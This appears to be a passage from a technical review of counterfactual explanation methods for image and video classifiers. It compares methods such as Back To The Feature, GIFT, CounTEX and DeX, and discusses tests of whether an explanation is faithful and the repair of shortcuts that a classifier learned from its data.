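The first term is small when the classifier gives the alternative class $c'$ a high probability. The second, the style loss, compares each of the $N$ edited frames with the matching original frame. Each entry of the Gram matrix $G$, here a 3 × 3 table, is the product of two colour channels summed over all pixels. The sum does not depend on where the pixels are, so moving a red square across a plain background leaves the Gram matrix unchanged. The style loss therefore allows an object to move but penalises a change in its colour. It is a weak check on shape, because a distorted arm can have the same colours as a normal one.

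The gradient passes back from the classifier through every denoising step and can shrink along the way. The method therefore starts with one denoising step and gradually increases the number to 15, updating the noise 100 times at each setting. This takes 1,500 updates and 12,000 passes through the generator for one video, compared with about 30 for LD-ViCE.

Wan-I2V also needs a text prompt. Wang and colleagues use the same one throughout each collection, such as "This is a synthetic video", so that the prompt cannot favour any class. They describe the explanations as faithful because only the target classifier guides the search. No other part of the search favours the alternative class, but the generator determines which movements are available. The researchers first had to fine-tune the generator on similar videos. For the moving shapes and the human actions, those videos came from the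 collections on which they had trained the classifiers.

### Three datasets and the "kicking" case

On Shape-Moving, the method changed a downward movement to a leftward, rightward or upward one. On MEAD, a collection of faces expressing eight emotions, it turned an angry face into a sad or happy one while preserving the person's identity. On NTU RGB+D, which has 60 human actions, it changed hand waving into taking a selfie, pointing or staggering.

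In one action example, the inversion stage kept an unnecessary movement out of the edited video. To turn a salute into a cheer, the full method had the person raise both arms on the spot. Without inversion, the person stepped to the right before raising both arms. The classifier was 98% confident in both clips, so the step was unnecessary, and a viewer might have mistaken it for part of the reason for the new classification. For actions, the number of inversion updates has to be set by hand, with fewer when the two classes are very different.

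The most useful result came from videos edited towards "kicking", which consistently showed a person stepping backwards and nobody kicking. Wang and colleagues then found that many training clips labelled "kicking" show one person kicking while another steps back to dodge. The classifier had learned to treat the dodge as a sign of kicking.

This is good evidence of a shortcut, because the edits led the researchers to a pattern in the data that they could check independently. A generator that received the word "kicking" would probably have drawn a kick and hidden the problem. The edits show that a backward step can be enough for the classifier to predict "kicking", but not that it ignores real kicks. Testing it on real clips in which someone steps back but nobody kicks would show how often it makes this mistake, as photographs of young bald eagles did for the image classifier in the previous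 section.

The classifier was also unusual because Wang and colleagues had trained it to resist adversarial examples, and it was only 54.2% accurate. The example therefore does not show how well the method would find shortcuts in an ordinary action classifier.

### An adversarial attack with better scores

Wang and colleagues found no publicly available method for generating counterfactual explanations of video classifiers, so they compared theirs with an adversarial attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that changes the classification and keeps the total change within a limit. They attacked their emotion classifier, which was 98.9% accurate on normal clips and 0% accurate under such an attack. In this table, LPIPS measures the distance between frames using a neural network's features, and lower is better.

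| Measure | PGD attack | Back To The Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| FID (lower is better) | 0.68 | 19.03 |
| FVD (lower is better) | 0.53 | 275.44 |

The attack scored best on every measure, but it didn't explain the classification because its changes were only faint noise. A person watching the edited video would see the same face with the same expression.

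SSIM and LPIPS compare each edited frame with the original frame. FID and FVD usually measure realism, but here the researchers computed them against the original clips, so they also reward small changes. An unedited copy would get a perfect score on all four. Only the fifth measure, the flip rate, requires any change. Together, the five measures reward the smallest change that flips the class, which for a classifier that is easy to attack is the invisible noise of an adversarial example.

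This also affects the other results. A method could improve all its scores by becoming more like an attack, and a higher SSIM does not make an explanation better. None of the five measures records whether a person can tell what changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the field still needs a fair set of measures.

Temporal consistency, which Varshney and colleagues report for LD-ViCE, does not solve the problem. They pass each frame through CLIP, a network that turns pictures into vectors, and average the similarity of neighbouring frames:

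$$TC=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\cos\big(\phi(f_t),\,\phi(f_{t+1})\big)$$

where $\phi(f_t)$ is the vector for frame $t$ and $T$ is here the number of frames. Strong flicker lowers the score. But a clip that repeats one frame scores a perfect 1, and a clip played backwards scores exactly the same as the original, since the pairs of neighbours are the same. On Shape-Moving, that would turn "up" into "down" without any effect on the score. The measure therefore cannot detect physically impossible movement, such as water flowing back into a jug. It also barely varied in practice, staying between 0.93 and 0.96 for every version and setting of LD-ViCE. A user can reasonably reject a clip that scores much lower than the original, but should not take a high score as a sign of a good explanation.

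### Choosing a method

LD-ViCE takes about 7 seconds per video, or 8 with the mask, while Back To The Feature takes about 2 hours for a 4-second clip. These times come from different graphics cards and tasks. LD-ViCE's time is for 16 small ultrasound frames, while the face and action clips in Back To The Feature have 33 frames and more than 30 times as many pixels in total. Much of the remaining gap comes from Back To The Feature's 12,000 passes through the generator. No experiment has compared the two methods on the same classifier.

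The methods also differ in how much preparation they need. LD-ViCE kept its flip rate of 1.00 on faces without fine-tuning the generator, though FVD rose from 28.1 to 35.5. On ultrasound, fine-tuning made no difference to the accuracy, but the encoder, which Varshney and colleagues did not adapt to medical images, removed fine detail. The unmasked edits had an FVD of 412 when compared with the original heart clips, but only 47 when compared with the same clips after compression and decompression, so most of the visible loss came from the encoder. Back To The Feature needs a generator fine-tuned on the right kind of video and manual settings for each new collection.

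Newer work has not changed this choice much. *Adaptive-Guided Latent Diffusion for Video Counterfactual Explanations with Multi-Scale Perceptual Refinement* (2026) strengthens the guidance when the output is far from the target and weakens it as the output gets closer, but its reported 19 seconds per video and flip rate of 0.989 on faces are no better than the figures LD-ViCE reports. *CounterVid* (2026) has a language model propose alternative actions for a scene, then generates videos of them to reduce the errors of video-language models. No target classifier guides the edit. *TRANSPORTER* (2026) is closer to an explanation because it generates videos that correspond to the probabilities a vision-language model assigns to its possible answers.

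LD-ViCE with an empty prompt is the practical choice for questions about appearance or for a first look at many clips. Back To The Feature is worth the extra computation when the classes differ in movement. It is a poor choice for finding shortcuts in the background, because every edited video begins with the original first frame. If a classifier recognises washing by the presence of a sink, the sink will still be there, and the search will have to find a movement that changes the class instead. The separate masks for place and time that Vasu and colleagues compute can indicate beforehand whether the classifier depends on movement at all.

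## Describing the edits in words and checking the words by experiment

Wang and colleagues found the "kicking" shortcut by watching many edited videos and noticing what they had in common. People can easily miss such a pattern. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) cites a user study in which 35% of participants missed a bias that researchers had planted in the classifier, even after looking at several edited driving scenes. GIFT instead uses language models to describe the edits and propose a rule that accounts for them. It then tests the rule on the classifier, because a rule can fit the descriptions and still be wrong.

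### From many edits to one rule

The first stage generates an edited version of each query image. Zablocki and colleagues used about 100 such pairs for simple computer-generated scenes and 150 for driving scenes. For faces, they made the edits with ACE. For scenes with several objects, they used OCTET, whose generator can also add, move and remove objects.

In the second stage, a vision-language model lists the differences within each pair, for example that the leftmost lane was clear and now contains a taxi. In the third stage, a language model receives all these lists, along with the direction in which each edit changed the class, and proposes the factors that recur. The classes are labelled only 0 and 1, so the model cannot infer a rule from their names.

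A single pair is usually ambiguous. If a red metal ball turns brown and the class changes, the classifier may be using red objects or red metal objects as evidence for the original class, or brown objects as evidence for the other class. Other pairs can settle the question. Three pairs were enough for the simple scenes, but the driving scenes needed at least 20 because the descriptions were noisier.

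Each of these stages can introduce a plausible error. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows that when ACE changes faces from young to old, it gives some women dark patches on the chin, because age and beards go together in the photographs of men. A vision-language model could easily describe such a patch as facial hair. "Dark facial hair" was among GIFT's candidates for the class "old", although Zablocki and colleagues do not trace its source. They found that the vision-language model sometimes described changes that were not in the pictures. The model that described the simple scenes had not learned to describe changes in shape or size, so the researchers left out classifiers that depended on these.

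In Zablocki and colleagues' experiments, the language model proposed the right rule for 11 of 12 classifiers when it received descriptions of the changes between the two images, but for only 4 when it received a separate description of each image. The separate descriptions also failed to reveal the planted driving bias, as did a language model that received only the names of the driving classes and had to guess the classifier's biases.

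### Testing a rule on the classifier

The fourth stage starts with a cheap filter. A model that answers questions about images decides whether the concept $c$ is present in each image, and GIFT computes how closely this matches the predicted class $y$:

$$\mathrm{DI}(c,y)=\frac{I(c;y)}{H(c)}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the concept's presence and the predicted class, and $H(c)$ is the uncertainty about whether the concept is present. The score is 0 if the concept's presence is unrelated to the predicted class, and 1 if it can be inferred with certainty from that class.

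A concept can correlate with the class without influencing the classifier. To measure influence, an image editor adds the concept to images that lack it, giving $x^{+c}$, and removes it from images that have it, giving $x^{-c}$. The target classifier $M$ returns 0 or 1 for each image. The effect on one image is

$$\mathrm{ICE}(x)=\begin{cases}M(x^{+c})-M(x) & \text{if } x \text{ lacks the concept}\\ M(x)-M(x^{-c}) & \text{if } x \text{ has the concept}\end{cases}$$

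and the causal concept effect (CaCE) is the size of the average over all images $\mathcal X$:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\,\Big|\sum_{x\in\mathcal X}\mathrm{ICE}(x)\Big|$$

For a rule that the concept indicates class 1, an edit counts as +1 when it changes the class as the rule predicts, −1 when it changes the class the other way, and 0 when the class stays the same.

The average does not distinguish between a concept that is necessary for the classification and one that is sufficient by itself. In an invented example, removing red objects changes the class in 90 of 100 images, while adding one changes it in 10 of another 100. The CaCE is 50%, as it would be if removal and addition each changed the class in 50 images. One would expect the first pattern from a classifier that detects red metal objects, since an added red rubber object does not satisfy its rule. Reporting the two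 rates separately is therefore better. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based* (2025) uses the probability that an intervention on a concept is sufficient, and stresses that people have to interpret the explanation in the context in which the method generated it.

Zablocki and colleagues first tested GIFT on 12 classifiers trained with known rules. The classifiers were trained on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, using six rules such as "contains a yellow rubber object". GIFT ranked the true rule first for 11 of the 12. The table shows the candidates for three classifiers, all based on the ResNet-34 network.

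| True rule | Candidate | Correlation (DI) | Causal effect (CaCE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow rubber object | Yellow rubber object | 44.3% | 67.2% |
| | Yellow object | 31.0% | 38.4% |
| | Small yellow rubber sphere | 14.1% | 57.6% |
| Metal object | Metal object | 88.9% | 24.2% |
| | Red object | 0.2% | 8.6% |
| Red metal object | Red object | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| | Metal object | 3.6% | 11.6% |

The last classifier is the only failure, because the language model never proposed "red metal object". When the researchers combined its two candidates by hand, the resulting rule had an effect of 61.6%, well above that of either candidate alone.

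A rule that is slightly too narrow is hard to reject. Adding a small yellow rubber sphere satisfies the true rule for the first classifier, so this candidate scored within 10 points of the true rule.

Even the true rules had effects of only 24 to 72%. The classifiers were at least 96% accurate, so most of the shortfall must come from imperfect edits or from mistakes about which images contained the concept. Removing "metal object", for example, means erasing every metal object from a scene that can hold up to ten. An effect of 24% does not mean the classifier relies on metal only a quarter of the time. The scores can rank candidates for the same classifier, but a low score is weak evidence that it ignores a concept.

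### Glasses, wrinkles and the left lane

GIFT proposed 27 concepts for a classifier that sorts celebrity faces into "young" and "old". The filter showed almost no correlation for several of them, including "detailed background" (0.2%) and "pale skin" (0.8%). Zablocki and colleagues measured the causal effect of seven concepts and several combinations.

| Concepts associated with "old" | Correlation (DI) | Causal effect (CaCE) |
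|---|---|---|
| Neck wrinkles | 28.1% | 3.0% |
| Wrinkles around the eyes | 20.7% | 9.0% |
| Glasses | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Grey hair and wrinkles around the eyes | 39.1% | 7.8% |
| Glasses and wrinkles around the eyes | 60.4% | 21.7% |
| Glasses and wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes | 65.6% | 26.8% |

Neck wrinkles had the second-highest correlation of all the single concepts but the smallest effect of the seven. Glasses had the largest effect, probably because people with glasses are more likely to be labelled "old" in the training data. But their lead over wrinkles around the eyes was small, at 10.5% to 9.0%, or 21 faces to 18 out of the 200 tested. The combinations are more convincing evidence about glasses. All those with glasses had effects above 20%, while the two without them had effects no larger than that of a single kind of wrinkle.

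Zablocki and colleagues see the small effects of single concepts as a good sign, because the classifier does not depend too heavily on any one of them. But the CLEVR results suggest the effects could also be small because the edits were not convincing enough.

The driving classifier predicts whether a car can turn right. Its developers had deliberately labelled training images with vehicles on the left as "cannot turn right". GIFT proposed 13 concepts, and three passed the filter. Dense traffic had an effect of 51%, dense traffic in the left lane 45%, and dense traffic close to the car 27%. The rejected concepts included red traffic lights and a wet road, which a person might well have accepted as reasons not to turn.

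Correlation alone would have given the wrong order, since traffic close to the car had the highest correlation of the three (14.0%) and dense traffic in general had the lowest (7.7%). The causal test did not rank the planted bias first either. A user who read only its top result would have concluded that dense traffic prevents a right turn, which sounds sensible but hides the bias. Dense traffic usually includes cars in the left lane, so one would need to fill every lane except the left one to tell this rule from the planted one.

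### When the editor changes something else

CaCE compares each edited image with its original, so it attributes every consequence of the edit to the concept. In an invented example, an editor adds glasses to 100 faces that a classifier labels "young", and the label changes to "old" for 62 of them. Some classifiers change their output after almost any edit, so the editor also adds a hairband of about the same area to the same faces as a control, and the label changes to "old" for 5. The effect beyond the control is 62 − 5 = 57 percentage points.

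The control accounts for the general disturbance any edit causes, but not for other changes the editor makes when it adds glasses. If the editor learned from photographs in which people with glasses tend to be older, it may add wrinkles along with the glasses. It adds no wrinkles with the hairband, so the control rate stays at 5 and the 57 points look like the effect of glasses. To check, one can restore the original pixels everywhere outside the frames and lenses. If only 18 faces are still classified as "old", the effect of the glasses themselves is 18 − 5 = 13 points. The other 44 flips required changes elsewhere in the image.

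An editor can also fail to make the change. If the glasses are missing from 30 of the 100 edited faces and all 62 flips occur among the other 70, the flip rate is 62% overall but 89% for successful edits. Someone should therefore look at a sample of the edited images, or have a question-answering model check whether the concept is there.

In the second version of the GIFT paper, Zablocki and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes other concepts are "relatively undisturbed". For faces, they use different generators to propose rules and to test them. This helps because a single generator could repeat the same unwanted change at both stages, and the test would then support a mistaken rule.

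Adding or removing a concept can be too crude for properties that vary by degree. Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, give the example of a young person whose hair gradually turns from brown to grey and then white. An age classifier may predict an older person when the hair is grey, but a younger one again when it is white, because some young people have platinum blonde hair. If the probability of "old" goes from 0.2 to 0.7 and back to 0.2 (invented figures), comparing only the first and last images shows no effect, even though the probability changes by 0.5 at each step.

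Penzel and Denzler therefore increase the strength of an edit in small steps and average the size of the resulting changes in the classifier's output. They also shuffle the outputs 10,000 times to test whether the pattern could be due to chance. They tried this on three classifiers, one trained on ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. In an image of a light-furred dog, darkening the fur flipped the prediction of both biased classifiers but not of the unbiased one. Darkening the background had a statistically significant effect on all three classifiers but flipped none of their predictions, so a significant effect can be far too small to change the predicted class.

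Researchers have used similar edits to test the explanations that vision-language models give for their answers. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* edits the features named in a model's explanation. It reports substantial gaps between the stated reasons and the behaviour of several models on 120 questions about images. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts tests of written reasoning to images and notes that the edits must look natural and still shift the prediction.

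### Moving the classifier's features along a word

*Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) presents CounTEX, which starts from a list of words and needs no edited images, unlike GIFT, which needs them before it has any words. CounTEX relies on CLIP, which maps matching images and texts to nearby vectors. To get a direction for "striped", it takes the vector for "a photo of striped object", subtracts the vector for "a photo of object", and scales the result to length 1.

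Earlier methods computed such directions from example pictures, so the directions depended on which pictures were chosen. Two random samples of pictures for "stripe" gave directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.73, where 1 would mean the same direction. Pictures chosen to show "green" also tend to contain grass, so the resulting direction mixes the two concepts.

The target classifier usually has a different feature space from CLIP. Kim and colleagues therefore train one small network, $g_{\text{proj}}$, to translate the classifier's features into CLIP vectors, and another, $g_{\text{inv}}$, to translate them back. With $v_i$ as the direction for concept $i$ and $w_i$ as its weight, the altered prediction is

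$$f_{\text{top}}\Big(g_{\text{inv}}\big(g_{\text{proj}}(f_{\text{bottom}}(x))+\sum_i w_i v_i\big)\Big)$$

where $f_{\text{bottom}}$ and $f_{\text{top}}$ are the parts of the classifier before and after the chosen layer. The method adjusts the weights until the classifier returns the alternative class, with penalties that keep the overall change small and most weights near zero. A large positive weight means that the image needed more of a concept, and a large negative weight means that it needed less.

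In one example, a classifier mistook a hippopotamus for a rhinoceros. According to the weights, correcting the mistake mainly required adding "water" and subtracting "field". Kim and colleagues then used an image editor to replace the background with water, and the classifier returned "hippopotamus". The edit is a much better test than the weights alone, but it changed both concepts at once, so it cannot show whether adding the water or removing the field mattered. This classifier was built on CLIP and did not need the two translation networks, so the example does not test their accuracy.

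For other classifiers, those networks can introduce errors. Running the formula with all the weights set to zero would show whether the translation alone changes the prediction. The word list also limits the result, because the method can only spread the change over the words on it. One of the lists contains 1,197 concepts, so some plausible combination will often flip the class.

Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, found this problem with photographs that a classifier had labelled private or public. CounTEX's explanations were repetitive and mentioned things not in the pictures. Their method, DeX, takes its words from the image. A vision-language model describes the photograph, and a language model reduces the description to tags. DeX then forms every combination of up to three tags, or 175 combinations for ten tags. It subtracts the direction for each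 combination from the image's vector and checks whether the classifier's answer changes from "private" to "public".

Many combinations may work, so DeX discards any that another one beats on both closeness to the original and confidence in the new class, then picks the three that differ most from one another. One explanation for a photograph of a driving licence was "license, woman, issuing agency".

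People may disagree about whether a photograph is private and why, so an explanation that seems obvious to one reader can seem odd to another. Neither reaction shows what the classifier used. DeX at least runs the classifier on every candidate. It also avoids unwanted changes by an image editor, because it never generates an edited image.

However, subtracting one concept can also weaken related ones. When Baia and Cavallaro subtracted "baby" from an image's vector, the vector's similarity to "one year old" fell as well. A flip may therefore be due to a related concept that the explanation does not name, and the user has no edited picture that could reveal this. DeX also only removes concepts, and it works only with classifiers that take vectors from the shared image and text space as input.

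### Editing one object at a time

*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) edits the image and needs only the classifier's predictions. It starts from lists of the objects in the query image and in a similar image of the alternative class. It then finds the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list into the other with the lowest total weight. The weights come from WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, so replacing a car with a truck should have a lower weight than replacing it with a tree. Users can rule out an impossible edit by giving it an infinite weight.

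An image editor makes the edits one at a time, and the classifier processes the image after each until the predicted class changes. A vision-language model can choose their order to suit the scene, or the method can start with those that most often separate the two classes across the dataset.

Making all the edits does not always change the class the classifier assigns. For two convolutional classifiers of driving scenes, the flip rates were 84.8 to 88.9%. Spanos and colleagues say the change is guaranteed because the list of edits leads to an existing image that the classifier already assigns to the alternative class. But the edited image only contains the same kinds of object as that image, and its layout, lighting and pixels are different.

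The researchers see the missing flips as evidence that these classifiers do not reason about scenes the way people do. That may be right, and it is useful that the method can fail visibly when the listed objects do not explain the decision. But the image editor could also be responsible. Image quality fell sharply as the number of edits grew, so poor edits may have prevented some flips and accumulated damage may have caused others. Applying the same number of unrelated edits would provide a control.

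Spanos and colleagues chose not to train the editor on the classifier's dataset, because it could then learn the same biases as the classifier. This makes the editor less likely to add a second feature that appears with the first in the data, as ACE does with the chin patches. But a general-purpose editor has learned associations from its own training images, and users still need to check for them.

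### Naming features without changing the image

DEXTER and TEXTER explain a classifier in words without making a counterfactual edit. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for text prompts that make a diffusion model generate images to which the target classifier responds strongly. A language model then uses the images to write a report on the patterns and biases behind the classifier's predictions of that class. This requires no training data or labels, which helps when the developers have not released them.

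The reports describe a class in general, so they cannot explain why the classifier labelled one photograph an auklet and not a cormorant. They also don't show which parts of a generated image affected the classifier. If the classifier responds strongly to pictures of a bird on a rock, the language model may mention both, even if the rock has no effect. To test this, someone would have to remove the rock from the pictures and run the classifier again.

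TEXTER, the method in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, starts from one photograph. It picks the six units in the classifier's features that contributed most to the predicted class and generates a new image that activates them strongly. A trained linear map converts the classifier's features for the generated image into a CLIP vector, and the method returns the phrases whose CLIP vectors are most similar to it. For a photograph of a cat among cushions, TEXTER returned "whisker spots".

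One test checks whether the generated image preserves the evidence for the class. With ResNet-50, the classifier gave 92% of the generated images the same class as the original photographs. With a vision transformer, the figure was 11%, but it rose to 99% when the researchers first separated the features with a sparse autoencoder. The images can therefore preserve enough evidence to produce the class, at least with the right preparation for each kind of network.

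This does not test the phrase, which could be wrong and still sound plausible. TEXTER chooses the phrase from about 130 candidates. A language model writes 100 of them from the class name alone, and a vision-language model writes the other 30 from the photograph and the class name. Most of the candidates for a cat will therefore sound right for a cat, whatever the classifier relied on. TEXTER also returns evidence for the predicted class rather than a difference from another class, so "whisker spots" could apply equally to another kind of cat.

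### Following one wrong explanation through the methods

The source tag from the horse photographs illustrates the differences. Suppose a newer classifier has learned to recognise horses by the tag, and a user receives the false explanation that it relies on the animal. Nobody has run this comparison, so the results in the table are predictions based on how each method works.

| Method | How the error could enter | What would catch it |
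|---|---|---|
| GIFT | The vision-language model overlooks the tag and describes a change to the horse | The method's own test, because erasing the horse leaves the tag and the classifier still returns "horse" |
| CounTEX | The word list has no entry for the tag, so other words such as "field" get the weight | Editing the named concept in the photograph, as in the hippopotamus example |
| V-CECE | The object list contains the horse but no tag | The classifier's answer after each edit, unless image damage flips the class |
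| DeX | Subtracting "horse" also removes features related to the tag | Editing the photograph, which DeX does not do |
| DEXTER | The generated images contain horses as well as tags, and the report mentions the horses | Removing the horses from photographs and running the classifier again |
| TEXTER | The phrases describe horses, so the closest match to the tag is still a part of a horse | Editing the feature that the phrase names |

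GIFT's test can reject the horse as an explanation without finding the tag. GIFT can find the tag only if one of the edited images changes it, the vision-language model mentions it, and the language model treats it as a pattern rather than noise. A user who already suspects the tag can skip to the last stage, painting over the tag in the horse photographs and pasting it onto others. The control is to edit an equally large patch elsewhere in the same pictures.

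## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the classifier

Painting over the source tag works when the user already suspects the tag. Otherwise, the user has only the explanation, and Bender and colleagues point out that there is rarely a correct explanation to compare it with. Several tests work without one. They change one thing, such as the classifier, the picture or the text prompt, and check whether the explanation or the classification changes as it should. They apply to sentences, boxes and edited images. Each test can expose a particular kind of unfaithful explanation, but an explanation can pass it and still be wrong.

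### Change the classifier

An explanation of a classifier should change when the classifier does. One can test this by keeping the photograph and the two class names, replacing the target classifier with one that works differently, and generating the explanation again. For the two horse classifiers, a faithful explanation would cite the rider for the first and the source tag for the second. The sentences about missing attributes fail this test because the system can write them from the photograph and the class names alone.

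*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes a version of this test that needs no second classifier. The weights hold everything the classifier has learned, so the researcher replaces them with random numbers and compares the new explanation with the old one. The researcher can randomise layer after layer until the whole network is random, or randomise only one layer.

The paper illustrates the idea with the function $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, for which a gradient-based explanation is the pair $(w_1,w_2)$. If the trained weights are 3 and 0.5 (invented numbers), the first input counts six times as much as the second. If random weights of −0.2 and 1.1 replace them, the explanation must change to $(-0.2, 1.1)$. A method that only traced the outlines of objects would return the same map for both sets of weights, so its map could not be describing the weights.

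*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) describes a related test, in which the researcher trains a model on random labels. This model can memorise its training images but learns nothing that applies to new ones. If the real classifier's explanations look like this model's, they do not depend on what the real classifier learned.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applies the same layer-by-layer test to a method that edits an image to strengthen a chosen output of the network. With the trained weights, the method changed a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, towards whichever bird class the researchers requested. With some layers randomised, it changed the photograph towards seemingly random targets. With more layers randomised, the term that keeps the image close to the original dominated, and the photograph stopped changing.

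A user can test a diffusion-based editor by guiding it with a random classifier. If the editor still draws a neat, long, flat bill on the auklet, the bill comes from the generator or the text prompt.

Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because any explanation with a random component will change anyway. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) warns that noisy explanations can score well for this reason. Diffusion methods start from random noise, so a user should first run the method several times on the unchanged classifier, then count only changes larger than the variation between those runs.

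The 2022 paper also explains why a good explanation can appear to fail. Randomising the layers near the output leaves the earlier layers unchanged, and some properties of the activations hardly change. Suppose a method multiplies each cell's activation by a weight, and the activation is 10 for the beak and 0.1 for the sky. With a trained weight of 2, the beak contributes 20 and the sky 0.2. With a random weight of −1.5, they contribute −15 and −0.15. A map that shows the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign, marks the beak in both cases. Some similarity after randomising the last few layers therefore doesn't prove that the method is faulty, and a comparison with a differently trained classifier is more informative.

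### Remove what the explanation names

The next test alters the feature that the explanation cites and runs the classifier again. For example, a tester might cover a beak marked by a box, or change the wings if a sentence names black wings. Kanehira and colleagues did this when they blacked out their tubes. A large drop in the predicted class's probability shows that the altered pixels influenced the output.

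Covering a bird's beak with a black square could lower the classifier's probability for either of two reasons. The square hides the beak, and it also adds a dark, sharp-edged shape that few of the bird photographs used in training had on the head. A drop in probability does not show which change caused it. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), which introduces ACE, describes the same problem for edits that add something. If the edit leaves artefacts unlike anything in normal images, a viewer cannot tell whether the inserted object or the artefacts changed the decision.

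Replacing the region in several ways helps to separate the two effects, as in this invented example:

| What replaces the auklet's beak | Probability of "Crested Auklet" |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 0.90 |
| A black square | 0.30 |
| A blurred version of the same region | 0.75 |
| Generated feathers and sky | 0.80 |

Comparison with the other rows suggests that the black square itself caused much of the drop in confidence. A user who tried only the square would conclude that most of the classifier's confidence depended on the beak. Blurring, though, probably understates the beak's importance because it preserves the colour.

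Filling the gap with generated content makes the input look natural again, and so closer to what the classifier was trained on. But the generator adds whatever usually belongs there. Next to an auklet's head, it may add an auklet's beak, and the probability would then stay high because the evidence has been restored. A user has to look at the filled-in pictures before concluding that the region was unimportant.

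Replacing a feature with a different one also makes the result ambiguous. If the generator draws a cormorant's bill in place of an auklet's, the auklet's probability may fall because the auklet's bill is gone or because the new bill is evidence for a cormorant. Replacement tests show what could change a decision, which may differ from what supported it. Bender and colleagues show a classifier that changes its answer from "blond" to "non-blond" when an edit adds a beard. A removal test could not have found this, because the original face had no beard to cover.

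Removal tests can also miss redundant evidence. If either the horse or the source tag is enough for a classifier to answer "horse", erasing only one doesn't change the answer, so each looks irrelevant when tested alone. The user would have to erase both from the same picture to see their effect.

### Plant a shortcut

Researchers can create a case with a known answer by training a classifier to rely on a particular cue. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, did this with small collections of images. In one, the classifier had to tell smiling from unsmiling faces. Every photograph had a watermark in the corner, which was bold in 98% of the smiling faces and faint in 98% of the others.

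A planted cue is useful only if the classifier learns it. To check this, the researchers divided the test images into four groups, one for each combination of class and watermark, and calculated the accuracy in each. The classifier was right on 94% of validation images, which had the same correlation between class and watermark as the training data. On test images with equal numbers in all four groups, its accuracy was 51.3% overall and 7.3% in the worst group, so it was evidently relying on the watermark.

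In another dataset, the classifier had to recognise blond hair, and the planted cue was gender. Its accuracy averaged 72.7% over the groups and was 38.2% in the worst group, so it must have used hair as well as gender. An explanation that mentions hair could therefore be correct.

If a method finds the planted cue, it can find that type of shortcut in that classifier. This is weaker evidence that it can find subtler shortcuts such as gender, which shows in many features at once, whereas a watermark is easy to see and has a fixed place.

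A dataset can also contain shortcuts besides the planted ones. Delzer and Bender found some by grouping the classifiers' heatmaps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done. Some tissue images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and by chance all of these images belonged to the same class. The blond-hair classifier's heatmaps often fell into groups by background colour. An explanation that named the black bar could be faithful, but a researcher looking only for the planted cue would count it as a mistake.

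### True and false counterfactuals

Suppose a classifier labels a face "not smiling", and a method edits the photograph until the label becomes "smiling". Delzer and Bender call the result a true counterfactual if the person is now smiling, and a false counterfactual if the mouth is the same and only a watermark is bolder. An oracle judges whether the edited picture belongs to the new class. The oracle can be a human expert or, as in their experiments, a classifier trained on data without the planted correlation.

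"True" and "false" describe the person's expression, not the quality of the explanation. A false counterfactual can be entirely faithful, because it shows that a bolder watermark is enough to change the decision. A true one can mislead if an editor adds a smile and also darkens the watermark. The result will count as true, and a viewer will probably notice the smile, even if the classifier responded only to the watermark. Adversarial examples also count as false whenever the oracle's output stays the same, so a false counterfactual reveals a shortcut only if a person can see what changed.

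The study uses the share of true counterfactuals, called feedback accuracy, to estimate how far a classifier agrees with the oracle:

$$\text{feedback accuracy}=\frac{\text{true counterfactuals}}{\text{all counterfactuals}}$$

If 30 of 100 edits are true, the feedback accuracy is 0.3. If the classifier relies on a watermark, a faithful method should produce a low value. An editor that drew a smile every time would score 1 and hide the classifier's reliance on the watermark.

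Delzer and Bender's main experiment tests whether false counterfactuals can repair a classifier. The method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses the smooth counterfactual explorer to make four edits of every training and validation image. The oracle picks out the false ones, and CFKD adds them to the data with the original image's label, so an unsmiling face with a bold watermark becomes an example of "not smiling". The researchers then retrain the classifier's last layer.

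The table shows the average accuracy over the four groups. "Both classes" means the cue is strongly skewed towards one value in one class and towards the opposite value in the other. "One class" means the cue is strongly skewed in only one class. The last column gives the best result from four other repair methods, which received correct labels for the planted cue.

| Task and misleading cue | Cue tied to | Before repair | CFKD | Best other method |
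|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | Both classes | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% |
| | One class | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| Smiling; watermark | Both classes | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| | One class | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% |
| Blond hair; gender | Both classes | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% |
| | One class | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% |
| Tumour tissue; colour cast from the hospital | Both classes | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
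| | One class | 75.4% | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| Stage of ovarian follicles; follicle size | Natural correlation | 72.5% | 83.9% | 82.7% |

CFKD came first in six of the nine cases and second in two. This is indirect evidence that the edits often changed the misleading cue, since adding them to the training data would otherwise have done little to weaken the correlation. But the figures measure how well each method repaired the classifier, so they do not show how often a person looking at the edits would have spotted the watermark.

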